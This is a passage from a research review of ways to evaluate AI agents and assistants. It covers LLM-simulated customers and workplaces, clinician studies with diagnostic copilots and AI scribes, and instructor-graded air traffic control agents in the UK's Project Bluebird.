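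The results also differed between two groups of Americans. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White participants who described their everyday English as mostly Standard American English, and 39.4% of the time with Black participants who described theirs as mostly African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. The difference in success remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 people in the second group were that old. Because the study selected participants by race and dialect together, it cannot separate their effects. Among participants under 35, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and differences between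 countries were not statistically significant.

A developer relying on the simulated average of 50% would have been almost exactly right about one group of Americans and more than ten points too optimistic about the other.

### Why one study found inflation and the other found errors both ways

The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Zhou and colleagues' main figures are averages over all 165 tasks, so the overall overestimate would hide any underestimates on hard tasks. Seshadri and colleagues deliberately gave the hardest tasks as much weight as the easiest. In the full set of shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.8% of the time when it also simulated the customer, so easier tasks must be more common there than in the sample of 18. Tests with simulated users are more likely to overestimate success on those easier tasks.

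Some of the underestimation may also be a statistical artefact. A task that the agent fails five times out of five with simulated users may be impossible, or the agent may have been unlucky. Any success with people then counts as an underestimate, because the simulated success rate is already zero. Likewise, if the agent solved a task all five times, any failure with people counts as an overestimate. Choosing tasks by their simulated results therefore produces errors in both directions even if people and simulated users are equally easy to serve. But this would not easily explain the 21-point overestimate on the tasks in the middle.

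Zhou and colleagues also calculated a calibration error, using the average over all simulated users to estimate how hard each task was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error was 8.1 points, the same as when groups of people were compared with each other. Yet it scored only 60.3 on the User-Sim Index because it behaved so differently from people. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best index score but a larger calibration error of 11.9 points. A developer who mainly wants to estimate the success rate might therefore be better off using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the simulated customer, even though it is less lifelike.

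### Whether oversharing explains the easy mode

Simulated users plausibly make the test easier by volunteering information, but neither human study isolated that behaviour. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) comes closer. It had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, covering telecoms, banking, retail and airlines, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. For each task, a language model converted the customer's private instructions into several pass-or-fail rules. Another copy of the same model then checked whether the simulated customer had followed all of them.

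In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated customer had broken at least one rule. Most often it gave information before the agent asked for it, although its instructions told it to wait. One telecoms customer opened by giving a name and phone number. Another said it was turning off Airplane Mode on its phone but never did, and the agent still passed.

Oversharing by the customer barely changed the success rate of the agent, GPT-5.5. When Jain and Sandhu compared conversations with and without oversharing, success was on average 4.3 points lower with it, but the direction varied between comparisons. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked about 0.25 fewer questions when the customer overshared. A weaker agent might benefit more from the extra information.

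Another possible reason people are harder to serve is that they follow instructions less precisely. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and judged who had caused each failure. The user alone was responsible for 62.2% of failures with people and 40.0% with simulated users, while the agent alone was responsible for 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. People misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it.

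This makes it harder to apply the human results to a real shop. Real customers also misunderstand things, but they have no script to misread. If a real Mei Davis decided halfway through to keep the bottle, the shop would have no reason to call the conversation a failure, but τ-bench would score it 0. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had scored 1. However, the researchers used a language model to screen out conversations with poor role-play, which should have removed some of those with misread scripts.

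The participants in both studies were volunteers, most of them paid, who played customers and had no real refund or flight at stake. A real customer might be angrier or more persistent, and would know things about the order that were not on the card. The human score of 92.7 therefore measures how much volunteers resemble each other, not how much they resemble real customers.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) gets closer to real use by simulating people who use coding agents, based on their recorded sessions. These people then read replays and marked what their simulated selves had written. They noted, among other differences, that the simulated versions wrote more formally or at greater length than they did.

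Asking the model to behave more naturally has not reliably solved the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite and overshared less, but it expressed doubt roughly twice as often as people did, and its User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt telling the simulated customer to use polite phrases sparingly. Calibration improved by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but worsened by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. The change also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level.

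### What simulated users do well

Simulated users are cheap. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, Gemma-31B, one of the models that followed its instructions best, cost about 1.75 cents per conversation. At that rate, simulating the customer in all 375 tasks would cost less than $7, excluding the cost of running the agent. Participants in *Lost in Simulation* were expected to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, so people would need about 60 hours to complete 375.

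Simulated customers are repeatable, so a developer can test each change to an agent on the same customers. Because simulated customers make fewer mistakes than real ones, a larger share of the failures come from problems in the agent that the developer can fix. An agent that cannot serve a cooperative customer who has all the details ready is unlikely to do better with a confused one.

A simulated success rate is hard to interpret unless the developer says which model played the customer. In *UserProxyBench*, the agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% when only the customer model changed. The lowest score came with GPT-5.4-mini as the customer, and without that model the scores ranged from 72.0% to 79.6%.

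Developers often care more about which of two agents is better than about their exact success rates. Zhou and colleagues consider simulated users valuable for such broad comparisons, which seems reasonable, since a simulated customer who is equally generous to every agent would leave the agents' ranking unchanged. But neither human study tested this. Each had people use only one agent, which left no human ranking to compare with the simulated one. Zhou and colleagues propose doing the large comparison with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. This would cost far less than doing everything with people.

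### Offices staffed by language models

A customer-service conversation has two participants, but most jobs also involve colleagues. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software firm, with working versions of the websites such a firm uses for code, files, project plans and chat. Language models play the staff, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. The 175 tasks include screening CVs, preparing a software release and planning a team's work.

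Each task awards points for passing checkpoints. To process a travel claim, for instance, an agent might have to open the bills, check the rules, consult a colleague and confirm the amount. Half of the score is the share of points earned, and the agent gets the other half only if it passes every checkpoint. An agent that earned two of four points would score 25%. In the 2025 version of the paper, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully completed 30.3% of tasks.

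Scores have risen since. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 50.6% of 174 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 47.7% when they could type commands directly into the computer. With a fixed menu of 60 tools instead, the same models completed only 24.1% and 25.3%, respectively. The way an agent connects to the office can evidently affect scores as much as a year or more of progress in models.

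The simulated colleagues also caused problems. Mak et al. had to repair them because they missed messages, ended conversations too early and worked from outdated information. Real colleagues do these things too, but in the simulation they were software faults whose frequency nobody had chosen. The staff of TheAgentCompany, like the simulated nurse on the invented ward, have no other work to do. The test can therefore show whether an agent asks the right person, but not whether a real colleague with other work would still answer the tenth question.

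Two newer simulated offices are more realistic than earlier ones, but neither includes real people. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that TheAgentCompany resets its environment for every task and has no history of past operations. *WorkWorlds* instead builds a company that exists before the tasks do. *AutoBuddy* (2026) generates an organisation whose employees have dated roles and access rights, and tests whether an agent can work out from mail and chat what needs doing.

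*OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model to simulate the workplace's software. When the agent asks for a list of patients or orders a train to move, the model generates the software's reply from a written description of the situation. This lets the benchmark cover 100 kinds of work, including emergency triage and customs processing, without building the real systems. But unlike a real database, the model may return something other than the data it is supposed to hold.

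In three of the cases they describe, GPT-5.2 ran the workplace and broke its specification, causing a competent agent to fail:

- In an emergency department, the agent had to discharge a patient and move another into the vacated room. GPT-5.2 added two empty rooms that did not exist, and the agent used one of them.
- In an IT department, the agent had to hand an urgent ticket to a database specialist. GPT-5.2 left the only suitable colleague off the staff list, so the agent gave the ticket to a manager.
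- In a returns department, GPT-5.2 decided that the 30-day return period had expired, although the task included no such check, and rejected a valid return.

Eight agents completed an average of 67.9% of tasks when Gemini 3 Flash simulated the workplace, but only 29.3% when GPT-5.2 did. GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight at doing the tasks, but this did not make it good at simulating the workplace. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.2, because the researchers had used Gemini 3 Flash to create the tasks and check that they were solvable.

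The agents' rankings differed less between simulators than their scores did. Tests with Gemini 3 Flash and a third simulator, Qwen 3.5 Plus, ranked 24 of 28 pairs of agents in the same order (85.7%). By a count from the published scores, even the faulty GPT-5.2 workplace ranked 21 of the 28 pairs in the same order as Gemini 3 Flash. This is some support for using simulations to rank models, but it compares simulators only with each other, and their rankings could still differ from those in a real emergency department.

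OccuBench can also test how agents handle problems that would be hard to stage on demand. When the researchers made the software leave out data without warning, nine agents' average completion rate fell from 67.5% to 53.4%. With visible error messages, it fell only to 62.6%. A hospital worried that its prescribing agent might overlook a missing kidney test could easily run a similar check, though it would still have to guess which data real records lack.

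### Hospitals inside a computer

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose the same approach for whole hospitals in *A Clinical Environment Simulator for Dynamic AI Evaluation*. In their design, a "patient engine" would simulate how illnesses progress and respond to treatment, and a linked "hospital engine" would track beds, equipment and staff workloads. The AI would use a realistic electronic record, and each of its decisions would change what happened next.

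The design would allow three kinds of test that fixed cases cannot provide. A patient could deteriorate because the AI ordered a scan too late. Testing one patient thoroughly could use up capacity that another needed. The organisers could also create several emergencies at once, or make systems fail, to see whether the AI copes. In June 2026, NDTV described the simulator as newly developed, but the *Nature Medicine* paper only proposes it. *CP-Env* (2025) built a related simulation, with language models as both patients and physicians from triage to team meetings, and found that most models struggled.

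Older computer models of hospitals, which don't use language models, simulate patients arriving, waiting and moving between departments to estimate how a decision tool would affect delays, costs or length of stay. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Dorosan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 3% of at least 886 studies of decision tools had used such a model. Those that did rarely looked at effects on staff wellbeing. A model of this kind could show a hospital that a good risk predictor won't save patients if intensive care has no free beds, which neither a benchmark nor an afternoon on a mock ward would reveal. But whoever builds the model has to specify how often clinicians follow the tool's advice.

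*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) simulates psychologists who accept, change or defer an AI's assessment of depression and trauma. It ran 480,000 simulations based on 276 recorded interviews, with no real psychologists taking part. The paper reports that adding a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's assessments by 23%. But in the program, the simulated psychologist starts with a fixed chance of accepting, set at 0.7, 0.5 or 0.2 depending on the patient's risk score, and a separate setting for friction turns an override into an acceptance whenever the override was unlikely enough. The rise in acceptance may therefore be a direct result of how the program was written.

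## Clinicians working with AI assistants in simulated care

In SimClinician, programmers decided how often a simulated psychologist would accept the AI's advice. Other researchers have measured this by giving practitioners an AI assistant and a staged patient. In these simulations, doctors rejected most plainly dangerous advice but seemed worse at resisting plausible mistakes. Researchers have checked very few of these results against live use.

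### A diagnostic copilot in a virtual clinic

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors from Madrid's public health service each see 20 patients in a virtual clinic (260 consultations in total).

GPT-4o played the patient, speaking aloud. The researchers chose 40 cases that were hard to diagnose, gave it a script for each, and told it to answer only what the doctor asked. It would report the results of a physical examination or a simple bedside test, but it refused requests for scans and laboratory work. The doctors took part from home in April and May 2025, without pay. They had no other patients waiting, and their mistakes could not harm a real patient.

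The copilot, made by the Spanish company Medsys AI, listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions the doctor might ask. It could not see the patient's script. A computer assigned each consultation at random, which gave 140 with the copilot and 120 without. Afterwards, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses, and three other family doctors marked them without knowing which consultations had used the copilot. The accuracy figures below account for differences between doctors and between cases.

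| | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the three | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 47.8% | 57.0% |
| Average length of consultation | 5 min 29 s | 6 min 4 s |
| First diagnosis matched the copilot's wrong suggestion | 19 of 47 (40.4%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |

The copilot raised the probability of listing a correct diagnosis by 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The gain in listing it first was smaller and could be due to chance. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the copilot.

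The gain may be smaller in a real clinic, because the doctors without the copilot could not look anything up, unlike the control group in the Oxford trial. Cusacovich and colleagues cite an earlier randomised study in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning when the comparison group had conventional reference sources.

The last row of the table concerns overreliance. When doctors could see the copilot's suggestions, its main suggestion was wrong in 51 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the mistake in 29 of them. Some of those doctors would have made the same mistake alone. To estimate how many, the researchers ran the copilot in the background during the other consultations, where doctors couldn't see it. It was wrong in 47 of these, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the mistake in 19. The adjusted difference between the two match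 rates was 17.0 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8. Because that interval includes zero, the study suggests overreliance but does not establish it.

In the published counts, doctors matched 47 of the 73 correct suggestions they could not see (64%) and 73 of the 89 they could (82%). Seeing a suggestion raised agreement by about 18 points when it was right and 16 points when it was wrong. The samples are small, but the doctors seem to have been swayed by the copilot's suggestions without distinguishing good ones from bad. They gained overall because the copilot was right more often than not.

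A benchmark could have measured the copilot's accuracy but not its influence on the doctors. The doctors' opinions would not have revealed this influence either, since they rated the copilot 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness. The study also doesn't show that a doctor and copilot together do better than the copilot alone, because the difference was not statistically significant and the estimate was very imprecise.

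The benefit appeared concentrated in the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 43.9 points. In the easiest quarter, it fell by 7.7 points. But the researchers counted a case as hard if doctors without the copilot often got it wrong, so part of this pattern may be the same statistical artefact as in Seshadri and colleagues' choice of tasks.

It is also unclear how well a voice model stands in for a patient. The researchers checked the transcripts for problems such as the simulated patient giving away the diagnosis or being too helpful, and flagged 16 of the 260 consultations. Excluding these barely changed the result. But a simulated patient that follows the script perfectly may still be unlike someone who is in pain, anxious or forgetful. The copilot and the simulated patient also both used GPT-4o, so the patient's answers may have been unusually easy for the copilot to process.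 The paper lists Medsys AI as an affiliation, which is another reason for an independent repeat.

### Dangerous doses in intensive care

Nobody controlled how wrong the copilot's mistakes were, but researchers in an earlier experiment at Imperial College London did so by writing the AI's advice themselves. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 38 intensive-care doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The patient was a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse.

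For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed the supposed AI's recommendation, and the doctor could change the prescription. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The researchers paid the doctors for their time.

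Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion and assumes the senior colleague would have stopped the unsafe advice. By the stricter 83% figure, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have reached the patient.

Doctors might catch fewer dangerous recommendations on a real ward. In the experiment, they had no other patients to see and no time pressure, and a third of the AI's advice was dangerous. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme doses in that advice could have made the doctors look more reliable than they are.

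If a real system gave unsafe advice once in a hundred times, doctors who stopped 29% of its safe recommendations, as these doctors did, would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. Not all of those stops would be mistakes, because experts disagree about the right doses in sepsis, but staff might soon tire of a system they overruled so often.

Two other findings depended on having colleagues available. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors. A hospital where juniors work nights without a senior colleague to call would lose that safeguard. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse followed a script and tried three times to persuade the doctor to accept the AI's advice. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in. That is too few for a reliable estimate, but a test with only a doctor and a screen could not have revealed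 the problem.

The doctors also wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, report that the doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. But they did not look significantly more at the explanations beside the advice, which are supposed to help people spot mistakes. They also did not go back to the chart or monitor more often.

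This is only weak evidence against explanations. The sample was too small to detect a modest difference, as Nagendran and colleagues point out. They also showed the same explanations with the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so even a careful reader might have found nothing in the explanations to reveal an unsafe dose.

Because the researchers invented the advice, the experiment tested only the people. It can't show how often a real system would recommend such a dose.

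### When the mistake looks plausible

Doctors may be much worse at catching less obvious errors. In *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, Lyell, Lustig and colleagues gave 34 medical students nine short cases, each with a chest X-ray. The researchers again wrote the AI's findings themselves, but this time the wrong ones were believable. The students diagnosed 60% of cases correctly without help, 81% with correct findings and 49% with wrong ones. They did worse with wrong findings even though they had been told that the system was sometimes mistaken and to always double-check it.

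The students worked online, with no patient at risk, and had less experience than the intensive-care doctors, so the two studies don't show how much of the difference comes from the subtlety of the errors. Still, a hospital that planted only tenfold overdoses would probably overestimate how well its staff catch errors.

All of these systems gave advice on one decision at a time. Agents that act over many steps may put more strain on the people checking them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve, and that long use of automation erodes the skills needed to check it. A session of about an hour might reveal the first problem if it included enough approvals, but it could hardly reveal the second.

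### Recording a handoff

When an assistant writes notes, errors can also come from what people say or leave unsaid. When a patient goes from surgery to intensive care, the surgeon and anaesthetist brief the team taking over, which is known as a handoff. In *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, Jalilian, Barra and colleagues (2026) built an assistant to help trainees practise handoffs. The assistant, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, listens in the background, sorts what it hears into a 38-item checklist and lists any items nobody mentioned.

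Two clinicians who teach handoffs first tested it by reading five scripted handoffs aloud. All five notes contained errors, 18 in total. Seven entries were wrong. For example, one named ephedrine when the speaker had said phenylephrine, a different drug for raising blood pressure. The assistant also left out five items, put three in the wrong place and added three, including a figure of about 50 millilitres for blood loss that the speaker had called "minimal".

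The researchers then recruited 20 trainees at the University of California, Los Angeles, of whom seven were medical students and 13 were first-year residents. They worked in pairs, playing the surgeon and the anaesthetist, and did one handoff with a paper checklist and one with the assistant. The assistant made more transcription errors with the trainees than with the two teachers. One trainee with a foreign accent found that it often got her medical terms wrong, and another saw "mcgs", short for micrograms, transcribed as "Mike's". A test using only the teachers' voices would have made the assistant look more accurate.

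The trainees also talked differently because of the recorder. One said, "We were more formal because we knew the AI was picking up everything." Another thought more carefully about wording. A teacher interviewed beforehand had worried that recorded trainees might avoid asking questions that made them sound ignorant, which would be a more serious change on a real ward. The effect could carry over to real handoffs because the recorder is part of the product, although one trainee said they got used to it.

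The study could not show whether the assistant made handoffs more complete, because the trainees were new to the task and stuck closely to their scripts. Jalilian and colleagues do not report that the hospital decided to adopt the assistant. They say only that the simulation let the people in charge of improving handoffs consider whether to try a commercial product in real handoffs.

### Testing scribes before buying them

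AI scribes are commercial products that turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a draft note. Ontario's government tested scribes in 2024 before approving a list of products for healthcare providers to buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) criticised the process. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), the tests used two simulated conversations, and all 20 approved suppliers had some problem with accuracy. CP24 (2026) reports that some scribes added blood tests or therapy referrals that nobody had mentioned.

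Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that the minister responsible replied that the errors had happened in testing, not in real appointments. This is a weak defence, because the test was meant to find errors before any appointments took place, and the province approved the products despite finding them. CP24 also reports that accuracy counted for relatively little in the scoring, which limited how much the test could protect patients.

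Doctors interviewed in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) objected that the models in the audit dated from 2024 and that newer ones are more accurate. They also said the audit ignored that doctors have to review each note before relying on it.

The second objection is valid, because nobody checks the draft when recorded conversations are played to a scribe. By this report's definitions, that makes the test closer to a benchmark than to a workflow simulation. The same is true of a larger test in Bristol by Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), described in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*. They had actors play both doctor and patient in eight consultations and gave the recordings to seven scribes. All seven made errors. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors, but doctors rated only 5.3% of the omissions as serious, compared with 18.8% of the invented details.

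Omissions are probably also harder for a doctor to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong. A simulation could measure how many errors doctors miss by planting errors in draft notes and having doctors review the notes between patients. None of the scribe tests described here reports doing this. The copilot and X-ray studies give some reason to doubt that doctors would catch every error.

Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, came closest to this kind of test. Nine family doctors at a mock clinic in Toronto each saw four patients played by members of the research team, two with an AI scribe and two without. Typing and writing took up 36.3% of the visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, but this measure excludes time spent reading the scribe's draft. The time from the end of the conversation to the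 finished note averaged 155 seconds without a scribe and 209 with one, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The paper does not report whether the doctors found the errors in the scribe's drafts.

The order of the visits also weakens the comparison. The patients always appeared in the same sequence, and each doctor did the first and third visits without a scribe and the second and fourth with one. Some of the difference could therefore come from the patients, or from practice the doctors gained in earlier visits.

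A simulation run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs shows how doctors can help identify problems in such tests. Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, had 16 specialists see patient actors while two AI scribes listened. Some visits included an interpreter or a noisy interruption. One doctor noticed that a note recorded no allergies, although nobody had asked about them. Cardiologists complained that the notes lacked earlier scans and blood tests, which the scribes couldn't access. Others pointed out that doctors don't normally say aloud everything they find when examining a patient, so the unspoken findings never reach the note. Fully solving these last two problems would require the hospital to connect the scribe to its records and doctors to say their findings aloud, not just a better model or more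 careful doctors.

### What live use has confirmed

The published copilot, intensive-care, handoff, Toronto and Veterans Affairs studies include no results from live use of the assistants they tested. The Toronto study was part of a project that also gave AI scribes to more than 150 primary care providers, but the paper does not compare the simulation with that live use. The best available check is to compare the simulated results with reports on live use of other products.

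| Result in simulation | Where the problem arose | Live evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scribes omit, change and invent details | Model | Doctors describe some similar errors |
| Doctors match wrong diagnoses more often when they can see them | Person | None |
| Doctors let some dangerous doses through | Person | None |
| People change how they talk for the recorder | Between the two | Doctors describe doing this |
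| Notes lack old test results and unspoken findings | Between the two | None |
| Scribes greatly reduce typing | Not a failure | A much smaller time saving |
| Specialists rate notes 36.2 out of 50 | Several causes | Higher ratings |

Only the last two of these seven results have live figures for comparison. Two others have doctors' accounts from Glauser's interviews, and the remaining three have no live evidence to compare. One doctor's scribe recorded that a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week did not drink, and the doctor corrected it. Another doctor repeats important details back to patients so that the scribe records them properly, much as the specialists in the simulation expected they would need to.

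Scribes saved far more time in simulation than in real care. In the Toronto simulation, the share of the visit spent on documentation fell by 25 percentage points. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports that visits were about 26% shorter with a scribe in a simulation at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which eight clinicians held 47 consultations. The same review says that when Kaiser Permanente, a large US health provider, gave a scribe to more than 7,000 doctors, it saved about one minute in the record system per visit. Glauser cites a study of five US academic medical centres in which scribes saved 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of patient care, or about 3% of that time.

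The headline figure from Toronto may have been the wrong one to use as a forecast. The whole visit, including time spent checking the note, was only 62 seconds shorter with a scribe, and that difference could be due to chance. The 62 seconds is close to Kaiser's one minute, though the two figures measure slightly different things.

Note quality, by contrast, was lower in simulation than in live use. Notes in the Veterans Affairs study averaged 36.2 out of 50, which Brunner and colleagues say is lower than scores from live use but similar to those from other simulations and first encounters with the technology. They had deliberately made the simulated visits difficult. In an outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, the scribe's notes scored 37.06 out of 40, compared with 34.6 for notes clinicians wrote about the same appointments. That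 comparison included only 18 pairs of notes, and the products and scoring differed from those in the Veterans Affairs study.

In the simulations, AI scribes saved more time than they did in live use but wrote worse notes, so a buyer can't assume that simulated results always overstate live performance.

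## Air traffic control agents graded by instructors

In the medical simulations, practitioners worked with an AI assistant or checked its advice. In Project Bluebird, a British research programme, instructors from the training college graded two air traffic control agents on the simulator exam that trainee controllers take. Both agents kept all the aircraft the required distance apart, but the instructors failed them on safety.

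### How the exam works

A controller looks after a block of airspace called a sector and tells pilots when to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Any two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Breaking both limits at once is called a loss of separation. Each aircraft must also leave the sector at the height agreed with the next controller.

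NATS, which manages much of the UK's airspace, runs Bluebird with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. New NATS trainees spend five months on a basic course, working through about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. The course follows requirements set by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed Machine Basic Training, a version of the course for AI agents, with help from controllers and instructors at 15 workshops.

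The agents control simulated aircraft in a digital twin, a software copy of the airspace. The twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*). It can delay a pilot's response to an instruction and show an agent only the forecast wind, not the actual wind moving the aircraft. For the exam, the researchers loaded Medway into the twin and made the aircraft fly as they do in the college's simulator.

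Developers could run the practice exercises as often as they liked. The researchers held back the exam exercises, as the college hides them from trainees. Each agent then controlled traffic in three 30-minute exam runs while an instructor watched.

The college grades trainees on six competencies, and the agents were assessed on four of them: safety, controlling (giving effective instructions), planning, and coordination with neighbouring sectors. For each run, the instructor wrote a report and marked each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A separate assessor then read the three reports together and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, an agent needed a satisfactory grade in all four.

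Unlike a benchmark, the exam has no fixed pass mark. The assessor looks into every mark below the highest and may forgive a small, isolated slip, but is likely to fail a candidate who repeats a mistake.

### Results for Hawk and Falcon

Hawk and Falcon were both prototypes. Hawk followed rules that its developers drew up from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon used an optimisation program to search for efficient flight paths that met its safety and exit requirements.

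| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

The developers learned what to fix from the written reports. In January, the assessor noted three cases in which Hawk's aircraft missed their agreed exit heights, including one miss large enough to involve two other sectors. The assessor also found Hawk's plans short-sighted. The developers changed Hawk to give exit heights more priority and to spot conflicts earlier. In August, every aircraft left at the right height, and the assessor praised Hawk for positioning aircraft early.

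Some of Hawk's improvement may be specific to the exam exercises. Carvell and colleagues describe only three, so Hawk probably faced the same ones in August, after its developers had read detailed reports on its first attempt. Testing it on new exercises would show whether it had become a better controller in general.

Slow computing may also have contributed to the January failures. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent, which he doesn't name, could plan, because it would otherwise have been too slow for a real-time exam. He blames processing power for the agent's failure and considers the underlying design solid. That is useful for a developer to know, but the failure still counts because a controller on duty can't pause the traffic to think. A benchmark with no time limit would have hidden the problem.

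The assessor wrote that Falcon had no losses of separation in any exercise, but that safety "was not ensured" in several situations. Hawk also kept aircraft apart throughout, but the assessor listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. The paper doesn't specify which of Hawk's two rounds those comments refer to.

### Why keeping aircraft apart was not enough

The college teaches controllers to give instructions that would keep aircraft separated even if the controller said nothing more. The aircraft must stay separated even if a pilot responds late or the wind changes. Carvell and colleagues illustrate this with two aircraft, BAW123 and AEU666. The following version of their example uses invented numbers.

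AEU666 is flying level at 30,000 feet. BAW123 is at 26,000 feet on a crossing path and has to leave the sector at 34,000 feet, so it must pass through AEU666's height. In three minutes, the two will come within 5 nautical miles of each other.

One option is to tell BAW123 to climb all the way at once. At 2,000 feet per minute, it would reach 32,000 feet after three minutes and pass 2,000 feet above AEU666. The other is to let it climb only to 29,000 feet and clear it for the rest once the two aircraft have passed. The table shows the vertical gap when they come within 5 nautical miles.

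| What happens | Direct climb to 34,000 feet | Climb stopped at 29,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as predicted | 2,000 feet | 1,000 feet |
| The pilot starts climbing 45 seconds late | 500 feet | 1,000 feet |
| The aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet per minute | 500 feet | 1,000 feet |
| Wind brings the aircraft together 40 seconds early | About 670 feet | 1,000 feet |

If everything goes as predicted, a program that counts losses of separation will record zero for both plans. If it also scored fuel use, it would probably give the direct climb a higher score. An instructor would mark the direct climb down, because any one of three ordinary surprises would cause a loss of separation.

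Errors of this size are realistic. Pepper and colleagues compared predictions with a week of real traffic and found that the twin's descent rates for Boeing 737-800s were off by an average of 566 feet per minute, while those of a standard industry model were off by 1,009.

The exam probably contained few such surprises. Carvell and colleagues leave exercises with realistically variable aircraft to future work, and they note that the twin can switch off the wind for agents that can't handle it. The instructors therefore had to imagine what might have gone wrong, which a count of actual problems would not show.

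A program could find the same weakness by running the encounter many times with different winds and delays, since the direct climb would fail in some of the runs. A newer Bluebird agent, Mallard, works roughly this way. Before giving any instruction, it simulates each plan under normal conditions, different winds, slow pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact, and it accepts only plans that keep the aircraft apart in all of them (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026, *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*). Mallard has shown promise in simplified scenarios but has not yet taken the exam. The twin's automatic scores also include some indicators of whether safety was assured. The instructors' lasting contribution may therefore be the standard they apply, much of which software could check once someone has spelled it out.

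Whether a machine should have to meet that standard is debatable, but it seems reasonable, perhaps with smaller margins. People need plans that work without further attention because they get distracted, while an agent could check BAW123's climb every few seconds and give another instruction if it started late. But the pilot might also miss that instruction or follow it late, and the agent couldn't give it at all if the radio failed.

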